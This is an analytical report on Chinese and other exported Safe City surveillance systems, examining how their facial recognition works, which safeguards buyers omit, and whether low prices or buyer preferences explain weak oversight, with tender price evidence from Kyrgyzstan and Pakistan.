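# Price competition and safeguards in exported government surveillance AI

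## What is sold, who buys it and what counts as a safeguard

A Safe City package is a bundle of street cameras, analysis software, police communications and a command centre that a company sells to a government as one project. The name translates *ping'an chengshi*, a Chinese model of urban security. The telecoms company Huawei sells this model in China and across the Global South, according to a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Nairobi got the first Chinese system in Africa in 2014. Governments in Asia, Latin America and Europe have also bought such systems.

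Researchers and rights groups often complain that governments install surveillance cameras before they have rules for using them. One explanation is that a Chinese firm's low price and a Chinese state bank's loan persuade a government to give up oversight it would otherwise have insisted on. Another is that governments that never wanted oversight choose suppliers that don't require it, and would do so at any price. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what a government gets when it buys a Safe City system and which safeguards could be left out.

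### From the camera to the police officer

When a woman walks past a junction in a city with the full package, a high-definition camera films her. Nairobi has more than 1,800 such cameras, and a wireless network carries their live pictures to a control centre at police headquarters, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. Up to this point the system is ordinary closed-circuit television.

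Facial recognition depends on the software behind the camera, which finds the face in the picture, measures its features and turns them into a template, a set of numbers that stands for that face. According to Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, the software compares the template with those of people on a watchlist and produces a similarity score, and the police set a threshold above which a score raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the police find more of the people they want but also stop more people they don't. The British government says in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that the police, as users of the system, have to choose this balance themselves.

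In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent British testing laboratory, examined the facial recognition algorithm that the police in London and South Wales use. At the settings the two forces had chosen, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, the chance of a false alert for a passer-by who was not on it was at worst 1 in 6,000. Every extra face on the list is one more chance of an accidental resemblance. If accidental matches are rare and roughly independent, the risk at a fixed match threshold grows in proportion to the length of the list, to about 1 in 600 for 100,000 faces and 1 in 60 for a million. Even at 1 in 6,000, a network that scanned a million faces a day would produce around 170 false alerts.

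Facial recognition can perform much better in real use than in the worst case. London's police counted 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, or about 1 in 300,000, against a watchlist of about 17,000, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). But British forces use it at chosen places, with a van or lamppost camera and plenty of officers standing by. The same rate is not a safe assumption for thousands of fixed cameras of uneven quality, in all weathers, with a watchlist of unknown length.

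A car passing the same junction is simpler to check. The software reads its number plate and looks it up in a list of vehicles. If it reads the plate correctly, the plate is either on the list or not, so there is no similarity score to dispute. But a plate identifies only the vehicle, so the police still have to find out who was driving.

If the woman's face raises an alert, it appears in the command centre, where operators have a map of the city and can send someone. By Huawei's own account, more than a hundred agents work in the Nairobi centre, and each emergency call appears on a map beside the nearest police, fire and medical staff. The centre supports over 9,000 officers and 195 police stations, according to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research group. Huawei also supplied the Kenyan police with more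 than 7,000 handsets. An officer presses a button to send video to the centre's screens, and the centre forwards it to police vehicles. In a product announcement, Huawei (2017) added that applications on such handsets can connect to a central database for "identity recognition", so an officer in the street can also look people up.

What the officer does next depends on rules, which can differ completely between cities with the same equipment. British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, sets out its procedure in its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). No one may act on the alert alone. A trained operator compares the camera image with the watchlist image, allows for crowding, lighting and the system's known performance, and decides whether anyone should approach the person.

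If a woman walks past a camera and her face matches nothing, the software used in Britain blurs her face and deletes her biometric data immediately. *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019), by the Serbian digital-rights group SHARE Foundation, reports that Huawei described storage in Belgrade that holds video and other data for up to a year. In Smart Cities World Forums' *Building an Open Platform for Safe Cities*, Bai Jianhua, a Huawei general manager responsible for government customers, listed the layers of the package as a platform that stores and analyses video, a command platform, and a data platform whose functions include "route tracking" and "relationship analysis". With these functions and the stored video, the police can later reconstruct where the woman went and whom she met, for a reason that nobody had in mind when she was filmed.

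### Who sells and who pays

The four Chinese companies that come up most often are Huawei and ZTE, which make telecoms equipment and assemble whole systems, and Hikvision and Dahua, which are known mainly for cameras. One project can mix their products. Huawei advertised in 2017 that Hikvision cameras work with its police network, and Bai presented the freedom to combine vendors as a selling point. The company named on the contract may therefore not have made the cameras or the facial recognition algorithm.

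Chinese firms have many competitors. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) describes a study of eleven African countries by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre. Most of the systems there had Chinese suppliers and Chinese funding, but the researchers also found American, Israeli and South Korean suppliers. German, French and Japanese firms sell surveillance technology abroad too, and appear in the Carnegie Endowment's surveillance index, which lists the technology each country has and who supplied it. The Japanese company NEC supplied the face-matching software that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the British police.

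In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Bulelani Jili (2026), who studies Chinese surveillance technology in Africa, places Chinese products within a global trade in intrusive digital tools. He argues that most governments want to draw on several suppliers rather than align with one power. If he is right, a buyer who dislikes oversight has many sellers to choose from, and the price of one country's goods may only partly explain what governments buy.

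The buying government usually pays in the end, by repaying a loan from a Chinese state bank. In CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, Jason Warner and Toyosi Ajibade describe financing that requires the borrower to use Chinese suppliers, an arrangement known as a tied loan. The eleven governments in the IDS study have spent at least $2 billion between them. Sometimes China pays instead. In September 2018 it agreed to fund the second phase of Cabo Verde's Safe City, and AidData's *China signs September 2018 agreement to fund Phase 2* classes the funding as a grant. China is also financing a third phase, which covers four towns and includes training for the technicians, according to Macau Post Daily's *Cape Verde signs financing agreement with China*.

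### How many governments have bought

The most quoted figure is seven years old and comes from *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The paper counted 73 Safe City agreements involving Huawei in 52 countries, using public sources in English and Chinese up to September 2019. Countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" accounted for 71% of the agreements, and middle-income countries also accounted for 71%.

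CSIS's count of 73 Huawei deals includes memoranda of understanding, which may not bind anyone, as well as contracts. Huawei's partner could be a private company, and an agreement could cover anything from a single neighbourhood to a whole country. The count is therefore of announced deals, which will outnumber working systems, and it leaves out whatever Huawei's competitors sold.

At least 26 African countries have Chinese Safe City systems, according to a newer count. David Shinn, a former American ambassador who blogs about China and Africa, reported it in March 2026 in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa*, crediting an article published the previous day in *China-Africa Security Radar*. The latter is also a blog, written by Lungani Hlongwa, a former junior officer in the South African Navy (ADF, *China's GSI Push in Africa Favors Regimes Over Civilian Security*,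 2025). The count therefore comes from one specialist who follows the subject closely, not from an official register or a large research team.

The tally also covers systems that are "operational, planned, or stalled". A new loan to Guinea from China's Export-Import Bank, for surveillance equipment at 324 sites in eight cities, prompted the article. ADF dates the $56 million agreement to 13 March 2026, about a week before Guinea entered the tally. Cameroon started earlier, in 2014, with 70 Huawei cameras in six localities and, by some accounts, hopes to have 24,000, the China Global South Project reports.

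Other lists give a rough check on Hlongwa's count of twenty-six countries. Warner and Ajibade name nine African countries that currently use Chinese surveillance systems. The IDS study covers eleven, and four countries (Kenya, Mauritius, Uganda and Zambia) are on both lists, which makes sixteen. Guinea, Cameroon and Cabo Verde bring the total to nineteen. Twenty-six is therefore quite believable, particularly since it includes planned and stalled projects, but about seven of the countries rest on Hlongwa's research alone. The number of African cities with Chinese cameras running today is probably smaller.

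### Safeguards that cost money

A safeguard is a rule, test or institution that limits how a government buys or uses a surveillance system, or that lets others check what it does. Safeguards can usefully be sorted by what the government gives up to have them. Some mainly cost money, and a minister who wants the system to work well might pay for them willingly. The others require the government to give up some of its freedom to use the system as it likes.

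Accuracy tests belong with the first kind. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, tested software for the British police and found settings at which it recognised people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups about equally well. The testers also warned that accuracy would fall if the police moved away from the settings they were using. Without such tests, a police force does not know how its choice of threshold will affect accuracy overall or for different groups.

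A technical audit examines a system already in use. The same laboratory examined the older software that the police use to search custody photographs, and found that in limited circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The police reissued their guidance on checking results by eye, and the government had a replacement algorithm tested for a trial in 2026.

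An access log records who looked up whom, and when. British Transport Police keeps similar records. Operators enter in the software what they decided about each alert, and engineers record the system's calibration before and during each deployment. Logging like this is cheap compared with other software, and the main expense is paying people to read the entries.

Huawei reports that 10,000 people have been trained on the Nairobi system. This training is perhaps a partial safeguard, but operators can learn to use the system without learning to question its results. The British railway policy addresses this by requiring operators to consider the conditions and the system's performance before they trust a match.

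### Safeguards that cost the government discretion

Specific law comes first among these safeguards because most of the others depend on it. In Britain, for example, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 regulates police use of biometric data and surveillance cameras. But Britain has no statute written for live facial recognition. The police there rely on common-law powers, which judges developed over time, and have to show that they have complied with four general acts on data, human rights and equality. It would be unfair to hold Guinea or Zambia to a standard that Britain, one of Europe's heaviest users of the technology, has not met.

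A human rights impact assessment is a study that a government makes before it uses a system, to identify whose rights the system may harm and how to prevent the harm. British Transport Police lists two similar but narrower assessments alongside its policy, one on data protection and one on equality. Such assessments are valuable because they are made while it is still possible to reject the system.

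Prior authorisation means that someone must approve each use beforehand. On the British railways, an authorising officer must give approval in writing and consider whether ordinary police work, a shorter operation, another location or less equipment would be enough. The officer belongs to the force seeking approval, so a judge would be a stronger check.

Serbia's purchase of new cameras for Belgrade is an instructive example of an unpublished contract. When SHARE Foundation asked the interior ministry about the cameras, the ministry replied that the purchase was confidential. The ministry was also asked whether it had done the data-protection impact assessment required by a new law, and it answered that the law did not apply yet, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia and Uruguay deploy Chinese biometric and surveillance technology*. The police director had publicly cited "significant research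 and analysis" behind the choice of locations, but the ministry said in its written reply that there was no such analysis. Serbians learned the number of cameras and the functions being tested from a case study on Huawei's website. Huawei took the case study down soon after SHARE wrote about it.

Auditors' access means that an outside body may inspect the logs, watchlists and settings. In England and Wales, a police inspectorate can examine how forces use facial recognition. An independent regulator can also set terms. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, publishes guidance on video surveillance that police forces must take into account.

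The last safeguard is remedy, a way for a person harmed by the system to get a decision changed or a practice stopped. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a court challenge to live facial recognition, led police forces to change how they use it, and the railway police refer to those changes in their policy.

### What a seller can build in

A seller can supply much of the first group but very little of the second. Huawei's platform, as Bai describes it, already has login checks, session limits and control over who may do what. A company could add a log that no user can edit, automatic deletion after a set number of days, blurring of unmatched faces, and a laboratory's accuracy report. It can train the operators, and could publish the contract if the buyer agreed.

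The seller cannot pass a law, appoint a regulator, give a citizen standing in court or ensure that the features it has built in stay switched on. The police can lower the threshold or change the deletion period at any time. Built-in protections hold only as long as someone outside the command centre can find out that an official has changed them.

Legal oversight also depends on technical safeguards. A regulator with full legal power to inspect a system will find no record of how it was used if the system kept no log. Some safeguards therefore have to be in the purchase contract before the buyer signs, and the buyer may not get another chance soon. CSIS warned that the high cost of replacing Huawei's equipment may lock countries in to it.

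## How low prices could weaken safeguards: the argument and its rivals

If some safeguards have to be in the contract before the buyer signs, whether they are included depends heavily on which offers the government has at the time, and at what price. Writers on Chinese surveillance exports often observe both that the equipment is cheap and that the governments buying it use it with little oversight. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, reported that Chinese companies helped open the Latin American market by offering equipment and software at a discount or for free. Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* warned that governments in Southeast Asia often use Chinese systems without a warrant or judicial oversight. Both observations could be true even if price had no effect on oversight, so anyone who argues that discounts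 weakened it has to explain how.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The foreign offer is cheaper than the other offers.
2. The buyer has a real choice between them and decides on cost.
3. Safeguards come only with the dearer offer.
4. The buyer valued those safeguards at more than they cost.
5. Rival sellers, losing business to the cheap offer, cut the safeguards in their own.

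The first four premises are enough for erosion, which means a fall in safeguards below what the same buyer would have required without the cheap offer. Erosion can affect one government and leave the others unchanged. A general race to the bottom also needs the fifth premise, because it is a claim about the whole market. In a race, sellers who used to include safeguards stop doing so, and even a government that never considered the cheap offer ends up with less protection. Evidence that one country dropped its audits to save money therefore doesn't by itself show a race to the bottom.

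The argument depends on the price the buyer sees when it signs. A system can win the contract by looking cheap and turn out expensive after years of maintenance and interest, so a high whole-life cost wouldn't refute the argument. The premise that buyers choose a cheaper system over a safer one is more fragile. Under a tied loan, a minister may be choosing between one Chinese package and no cameras at all, with no safer offer to turn down. A minister who buys a Chinese system to please Beijing, or because somebody bribed him, isn't deciding on cost.

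### Two offers and three governments

Suppose two companies sell camera systems that do the same job, and a government wants one enough to pay either price. Company A charges 108, including 8 for safeguards such as an accuracy test and an access log with staff to read it. Company B charges 80 and provides no safeguards. Buying from B saves 28, so the government will choose A only if it values the safeguards at more than 28.

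A government that values safeguards at 30 buys A, which has them, despite the discount on B, which doesn't. A government that values them at 10 buys B. If both systems had cost 100 before safeguards, it would have paid the extra 8 for A, so B's lower price caused the loss of safeguards. A government that values safeguards at 0 buys B either way, so the discount doesn't reduce its citizens' protection.

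| Value the buyer puts on safeguards | A costs 108, B costs 80 | A costs 108, B costs 100 | B costs 80, and safeguards can be added for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | A | B with safeguards |
| 10 | B without safeguards | A | B with safeguards |
| 0 | B without safeguards | B without safeguards | B without safeguards |

When the two systems cost the same, every government that values safeguards above 8 buys them. When B's price drops to 80, only governments that value them above 28 do. So the discount stops governments that value safeguards at between 8 and 28 from buying them, a range as wide as the discount. Even a huge discount does little harm if most governments are either firmly committed to oversight or indifferent to it, because hardly any fall in that range, but a modest discount does a lot of harm if many are lukewarm.

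If buyers can add the same safeguards to B for 8, as in the last column, the lukewarm government pays 88 and gets a protected system for 20 less than A. The loss disappears, even though the discount has not changed. In this example, the discount does harm only when buyers must give up the safeguards to get it.

Lower camera prices might even strengthen oversight. Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) treats ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their income rises. If oversight works the same way, a government that has saved 20 on cameras should be slightly more willing to spend 8 on checking them.

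In practice, adding safeguards later is likely to cost more than including them at the start, because engineers have to fit a log to software designed without one, and perhaps only the original vendor can do it. If adding them later costs 15, a government that values safeguards at 20 still pays, but one that values them at 10 doesn't, and erosion now affects every government that values them between 8 and 15. The extra cost of adding safeguards to the cheap system matters as much as the discount, but discussions of price usually leave it out.

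Recipients of Chinese equipment have sometimes kept or added protections. In Malta, where citizens objected to facial recognition, the director of a project with Huawei said that the data would stay in the country under a retention policy and that Huawei would not operate the equipment (Greitens, 2020, *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*). Peterson and Hoffman report that the French city of Valenciennes accepted 240 facial recognition cameras from Huawei as a gift but does not use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition.

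The French ban applied to free cameras just as it would have to expensive ones. Most safeguards that limit a government's discretion also apply regardless of the cameras' price. Passing a law, giving a judge the power to approve searches or publishing a contract costs about the same whoever sells the cameras. The claim that safeguards come only with the more expensive offer therefore looks false for safeguards of this kind.

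Low prices could still weaken legal safeguards if the lender behind the more expensive offer insists on them. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), a paper on African demand for these systems, contrasts foreign aid conditional on democratic reforms with Chinese aid, which comes without political conditions. If the more expensive loan would have required a data-protection law and the cheaper one did not, choosing the cheaper loan could leave a country without the law as well as without an audit.

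### Governments that never wanted safeguards, and governments that could not afford cameras

The main rival explanation is selection, meaning that the buyer never wanted oversight. In the example, this is the government that values safeguards at 0. Some governments probably give them a negative value. A ruling party that wants to watch its opponents may be willing to pay 15 to avoid needing a judge's approval. Since A's price is 108, that party would choose B at any price up to 123, even if B cost more than A.

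The model in *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) allows for buyers who demand more when the supplier behaves worse, such as dictators buying weapons. The surveillance market may be similar, at least in part. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

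Selection depends on a government not wanting oversight, so it doesn't cover every government that actively wants cameras. Greitens divides the explanations for Chinese sales into "push" factors, such as Beijing's strategic interests, and "pull" factors, such as a high crime rate in the buying country. A mayor whose city has a very high murder rate feels a strong pull towards cameras, but he may have no objection to an auditor. He could easily be one of the lukewarm buyers whose safeguards depend on the price.

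The governments discussed so far could all afford either system, but the volume effect involves governments that buy only because the price has fallen. One such government might value the cameras at 90 and the safeguards at 10. At a price of 100 it buys neither system, but when B is offered at 80 it buys B. The cheap offer hasn't eroded any safeguards, because without it the country would have had no cameras and no rules for them. But its citizens are now watched by cameras that nobody supervises.

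The volume effect may well be large in Africa. DFRLab describes soft loans from the Export-Import Bank of China as crucial to making public security platforms affordable for Nairobi and other African governments. Low prices could therefore greatly increase the amount of unsupervised surveillance worldwide without lowering any government's standards.

### The minister's valuation and the citizens'

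In practice, an official signs the contract and other people are filmed, so the single buyer assumed so far is a simplification. Suppose the minister values safeguards at 10 and the citizens, who ultimately pay for the system, value them at 40. B is then better than A by 18 for the minister, but A is better than B by 12 for the citizens.

Legal scholars have debated a very similar problem. In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996) argued that whether competition makes rules laxer is a separate question from whether the laxer rules are worse. Richard Revesz held that competition between US states would loosen environmental rules and that this was efficient because it brought growth that citizens wanted. Swire replied that this conclusion assumes that officials can measure every cost and benefit, that pollution stays inside the state, and that governments always do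 what their citizens prefer.

Spillover across borders matters less for street cameras than for smoke pollution, but Swire's other two objections apply quite directly. The minister can see the size of the discount, but nobody can say in advance how many people the police will wrongly stop or how to value that harm. The officials who choose the system may also gain from the lack of oversight.

This matters for what counts as erosion. If the minister values safeguards at 5 and they cost 8, he leaves them out even when both systems cost 100. His citizens lose 32 (the 40 they would have gained, less the 8), but a cheap offer didn't cause that loss. The premise about the buyer's valuation is also about whoever actually decides, so an opinion poll showing that citizens care about privacy wouldn't establish it.

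### Races to the bottom and to the top

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from American company law. Businesses could choose which state to incorporate in, so states loosened their rules to attract them. Justice Louis Brandeis described the race in 1933 as "one not of diligence but of laxity", and in 1974 the law professor William Cary condemned it as a "race for the bottom". Later writers applied the idea to states and countries that lower their environmental or labour standards to win factories.

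Trade can also raise standards. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, explains the "California effect", in which companies that want to sell in a big, strict market build everything to its standard because one production line is cheaper than two. She argues that the European Union has this effect worldwide. The effect requires a jurisdiction with a large market, regulators who can enforce rules and a willingness to make strict ones. The rules must target something that can't move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impossible or uneconomic to keep different standards for different places.

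Surveillance systems probably fail the last test, because a company can sell the same camera everywhere and easily supply software that blurs faces in one country and stores them in another. Valenciennes got the full equipment and French law limited its use, so the law gave Huawei no reason to build a different camera for other buyers.

Data law looks more promising. *Trading Up in the Transatlantic Relationship* (Princen, 2004) compared two disputes in which Europe restricted or threatened to restrict imports from the United States and Canada. It found a California effect from Europe's data protection directive but not from its ban on hormone-treated beef. A government that wants to do data business with Europe may therefore pass a data-protection law regardless of which cameras it buys, though such a law can easily exempt the police.

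The comparison with company law has limits. In the classic race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules to attract businesses. In the Safe City market, companies compete to sell to governments, which write the rules that bind them as customers, so no country needs to repeal anything to attract Huawei. The two cases still share the idea that an undercut competitor has to follow or lose business.

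Regulatory races seem to be uncommon even in the fields where the idea is usually applied. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. For a race to happen, firms must move across borders in response to regulation, and governments must design their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both conditions rarely hold. Far more often, political pressures within each place produce a patchwork of different rules, much as people settle in towns whose taxes and services suit them. This resembles selection, in which governments that want different things end up with different suppliers.

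### Would rival sellers cut their safeguards?

Shleifer uses child labour to show how bad conduct could spread among sellers. If one firm hires children, who are cheaper than adults, it can lower its prices, and its competitors must hire children too or go out of business. In a less extreme version, competitors can survive without hiring children, but their profits shrink, and owners with less income are willing to spend less on behaving ethically. He thinks competition may still be good for ethics in the long run, because it makes societies wealthier, and wealthier societies spend more on ethical behaviour.

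Dewatripont and Tirole dispute the short-run part. They model sellers who care about profit and also, to some extent, about the harm they do. Fiercer competition makes it easier to lose a customer by behaving well. But it also squeezes the profit on each customer, so a lost sale costs less and the seller's conscience weighs more by comparison. They show that the two effects cancel exactly when prices can move freely, the seller's concern grows in proportion to what it sells, and good conduct costs the same for each unit sold. The seller then chooses the level of ethical conduct *a* at which

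αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side of the equation is the social benefit of a little more good conduct, multiplied by α, the weight the seller gives that benefit. The right side contains the extra cost of production and the extra cost to the buyer, which is negative if the buyer likes good conduct. A seller's safeguards therefore depend on its own values, what safeguards cost and what its customers think of them, but not on the number of competitors, which isn't in the equation.

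The result doesn't hold when prices can't adjust. In the model, if customers prefer bad conduct, a conscientious seller that has already cut its price until it makes no profit behaves more like its less scrupulous rivals. A European or American company facing a competitor with cheap state finance might be in that position.

In the example, though, dropping safeguards would not win A's seller any business. Its price would fall from 108 to 100, but B would still cost 80. Buyers who choose on cost would still choose B, and the seller would lose its only customers, the governments that value safeguards above 28. Cutting safeguards pays only if the two systems are already close in price, or if some buyers will pay a good deal extra for the company's name or for good relations with its home country. If they would pay 5 extra, A without safeguards could compete when B is 3 cheaper, but not when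 B is 20 cheaper. So the very large discounts that would make erosion plausible also make sellers less likely to compete by cutting safeguards, unless other governments subsidise their own companies to match.

Sellers can also compete to please customers who dislike rules, even without competing on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages and testing stations. Those with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The paper argues that the pressure to be illegally lenient is greatest where rules restrict price competition, because leniency is then one of the few things a garage can still offer. If surveillance companies behaved like this, safeguards would fall across the market even if every system had the same price, so a general decline in safeguards would not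 be enough to show that cheap supply had caused it.

### What each explanation predicts

If low prices weaken safeguards, the safeguards that cost money should go first. A government trying to save money will skip the accuracy test, the technical audit and the staff who read the logs. It has little reason to keep the contract secret or deny judges the power to approve searches, since neither saves much money. If price were the only cause, the result would be a country with decent laws and a published contract where the police never tested the software.

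Selection by governments that want to avoid oversight should produce almost the reverse pattern. Such a government may willingly pay for accuracy, training and password controls, since it too wants the system to find the right person. It will resist regulators, courts and freedom of information requests. Serbia's refusal to disclose its purchase of cameras for Belgrade, for instance, can hardly have been meant to save money. The contrast is imperfect, because regulators need salaries as well as powers, and a more expensive loan could come with legal safeguards as a condition. Still, if the expensive safeguards were present and the free ones missing, it would be hard to blame price.

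If the erosion argument is right, similar buyers will also demand fewer safeguards when offers are cheaper. The buyers must be similar in income, crime, law and politics, because cheap credit does not reach governments at random. Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China are more likely to adopt its systems, and a lender that favours certain governments may happen to favour those that dislike oversight. The comparison should also use the prices of the systems before anyone adds safeguards. Of the 28 that separates A from B, 8 is the price of the safeguards, so systems without them will look cheaper in any list of contracts even if discounts have no effect on anyone's choice.

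Comparing the purchases of a single government that buys from several countries is a better test, because its politics are the same for each purchase. If erosion is the explanation, its more expensive systems should come with safeguards and its cheap ones without. If selection is the explanation, it should go without safeguards whoever the seller is. Some sellers in democracies have been willing to supply such buyers. Peterson and Hoffman mention a French company whose technology Libyan security agents used to spy on journalists under Muammar Gaddafi.

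The explanations differ most over what would happen if the discount ended and B cost 100. The lukewarm government would go back to paying for safeguards. The government that valued cameras at 90 would stop buying them. The government that dislikes oversight would pay the higher price and change nothing else. Tighter Chinese lending would roughly test these predictions, as would renewing a discounted system at full price.

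If the volume effect is at work, plentiful credit should increase the number of countries with systems, the new buyers should be poorer than the earlier ones, and the earlier buyers' safeguards should stay the same. A rise in the total number of unsupervised systems fits both the volume effect and the erosion of safeguards, so only a comparison of the same government's standards before and after a cheap offer can distinguish them.

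Evidence of a race to the bottom has to come from the low-priced competitor's rivals. If there is a race, their contracts should lose safeguards only after the competitor enters the market, including contracts with customers to whom it made no offer.

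## Whether the exported systems are cheap

The argument that low prices weaken safeguards depends on the foreign offer, usually a Chinese one, being cheaper than the others. "Cheap" can mean four things, and a system can be cheap in one sense but expensive in another.

A low purchase price means that the supplier charges less than a rival would for the same system. Cheap credit lowers the yearly repayments but not the price, so it can hide a high price. Suppose a government borrows the whole price and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. A system priced at 130 and financed at 3% interest then costs about as much each year as one priced at 100 and financed at 6%. A company whose customers can borrow at 3% can therefore charge 30% more than a rival whose customers borrow at 6% and look about equally affordable to a finance minister.

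A low whole-life cost means that the buyer also pays little after signing for maintenance, software licences, interest and replacements. A bundle such as a Safe City package can also save the buyer work, since the government doesn't have to hire several companies and make their products work together. A police ministry with few engineers might well pay extra for that.

Writers often fail to distinguish these meanings. *Exporting Orwell* (2025), an opinion piece in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, describes Western alternatives as "pricier, fragmented" and Chinese offers as one-stop systems with cheap credit, but gives no prices. CSIS likewise names affordability as part of the appeal of Huawei's products without giving supporting figures.

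### Contracts of about the same size

The broadest comparison of contract values comes from Beraja and colleagues, who collected 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. The median Chinese export contract was worth $22.5 million, compared with $21.5 million for contracts from other countries. On the face of it, Chinese systems are slightly more expensive.

These medians are a weak guide to prices. The researchers could see the value of only about 5% of the deals. Their main sample has 1,488 deals, 238 of them Chinese, so if that share is the same for every country, the Chinese median rests on about a dozen contracts. Companies also choose which values to announce, and they may prefer to announce big ones.

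The data don't record how many cameras each contract bought. If $22 million buys 2,000 cameras from a Chinese company and 1,000 from a German one, the contracts are the same size but the Chinese cameras cost half as much each. This could easily happen if governments set a budget first and then buy as much as it will cover. But the data would show the same median contract sizes if the Chinese company delivered fewer cameras than the German one.

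Even when the number of cameras is known, dividing a contract's value by that number doesn't give a price that buyers can compare. In Shanghe County in eastern China, Hikvision won a police contract worth an estimated $33 million for about 1,900 facial recognition cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision to deploy 1,900 cameras with face biometrics*. That is about $17,000 per camera, but the contract is a 12-year partnership that includes connecting the cameras into one system. The cameras that Huawei gave Valenciennes were worth about €8,300 each. Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes.

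### A tender with three prices

A better test is a tender in which several companies price the same system at the same time. Kyrgyzstan held one for the second stage of its Safe City project, which was to put equipment at 306 points across the country, 266 fixed and 40 mobile. The local news agency 24.kg published the three bids in *Safe City* and later reported the result.

| Bidder | Bid, million soms | Per point, million soms | Result |
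|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Sunwin (China) | 2,654.6 | 8.7 | Won |
| Vega (Russia) | 4,802.3 | 15.7 | Rejected for missing tax and social fund certificates |
| Security of Information Systems | 5,067.8 | 16.6 | Second place |

The Chinese company Shenzhen Sunwin bid about $30 million at recent exchange rates, 45% below Vega's $55 million and 48% below the third company's $58 million. The tender committee found that Shenzhen Sunwin met the essential requirements, so it wasn't simply offering a smaller system.

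In an earlier auction for the same project, companies bid the sum they wanted from each traffic fine that a driver paid. Vega asked for 211 soms on one lot and 224 on the other, and a Russian rival, Information Systems Security, asked for 214 and 225, according to 24.kg's *Safe City. How much will the state pay for a violation?* The rival's name suggests that it was the third company in the later tender, translated differently. If so, the two Russian companies had priced within 1.5% of each other, and the later gap opened when a Chinese company joined the bidding.

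This is the best public evidence that a Chinese system can be far cheaper than its competitors, but it has limits. No Western company bid, as far as the reports show, and the system is mainly for traffic enforcement. *How Road Conditions in Bishkek Have Changed*, an article by the Central Asian reporting network CABAR, explains that the suppliers put up the money themselves and are repaid partly from drivers' fines. The bids are therefore estimates of the project's cost, not sums the treasury paid. Police do use the recordings in criminal investigations, and had made 1,992 requests for them by the time CABAR published the article.

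A low bid also doesn't guarantee a low final cost. Shenzhen Sunwin was meant to install the equipment in 2020 but was still working on it after October 2021. Kyrgyz authorities detained the minister of digital development on suspicion of extorting 2.6 million soms for permission to extend the work, according to 24.kg's *New Safe City cameras to be installed in Bishkek and Tokmak cities*.

The tender supports another premise of the erosion argument, that buyers decide on price. Its rules awarded the contract to the lowest bidder that had paid a security deposit. A company that adds an accuracy test or a tamper-proof log that the tender documents don't require only makes its bid less likely to win. Safeguards have to be in the requirements, so that every bidder must include them in its price.

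The Chinese bid was about 2.1 billion soms lower than Vega's. If Vega's system had come with better safeguards, the Kyrgyz government would have had to value them at more than that to choose it. But a tenth of the saving, about $2.5 million, would pay for a good deal of testing and for staff to read the logs.

Pakistan's tenders are less useful because no company from outside China bid. Huawei was the only bidder in Lahore. The Express Tribune's *10,000 surveillance cameras to be installed in Lahore* quotes an official as saying that the company voluntarily cut its bid from 16 billion rupees to 12 billion, including operation and maintenance. With no other bid for comparison, the 25% discount could mean either that the final price was low or that the opening price was too high. In Islamabad, a Chinese state bank made its loan conditional on Huawei getting the contract, so nobody else could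 compete.

In Quetta, a consortium led by Huawei competed with one led by ZTE. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, one chief minister of the province approved the Huawei consortium as the "lowest evaluated bidder", but his successor chose the ZTE consortium, which had bid the lowest price. An evaluated price normally accounts for quality and other terms as well as the bid price. A buyer can therefore consider safeguards when comparing offers, but officials who want the cheapest contract may overrule the result.

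The best evidence would be a tender in which Chinese and Western companies priced the same full Safe City package, but none seems to be public.

### Cheap cameras and expensive software

Evidence on the cameras alone is older but more consistent. According to the trade magazine SDM, the research firm IHS Markit found that average prices outside China fell in 2016 and that Chinese manufacturers' low prices were a major cause. In 2015 a commenter on IPVM, a website that covers the video surveillance industry, wrote that Hikvision's prices in North America were 30–50% lower than those of the Swedish manufacturer Axis, with similar local staff and support, but doubted that Hikvision could continue to offer this. Memoori's *Global Video Surveillance Market Is Unbalanced* criticizes "aggressive pricing strategies" by Hikvision and Dahua in Western markets.

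These reports come from the security trade, which has its own interest in the subject, and they describe the market as it was some years ago. The headline of Security World Market's *Surveillance industry faces unprecedented price increases* suggests that the market may be changing. A discount that Hikvision offered in 2015 is not a reliable guide to what a government would pay now.

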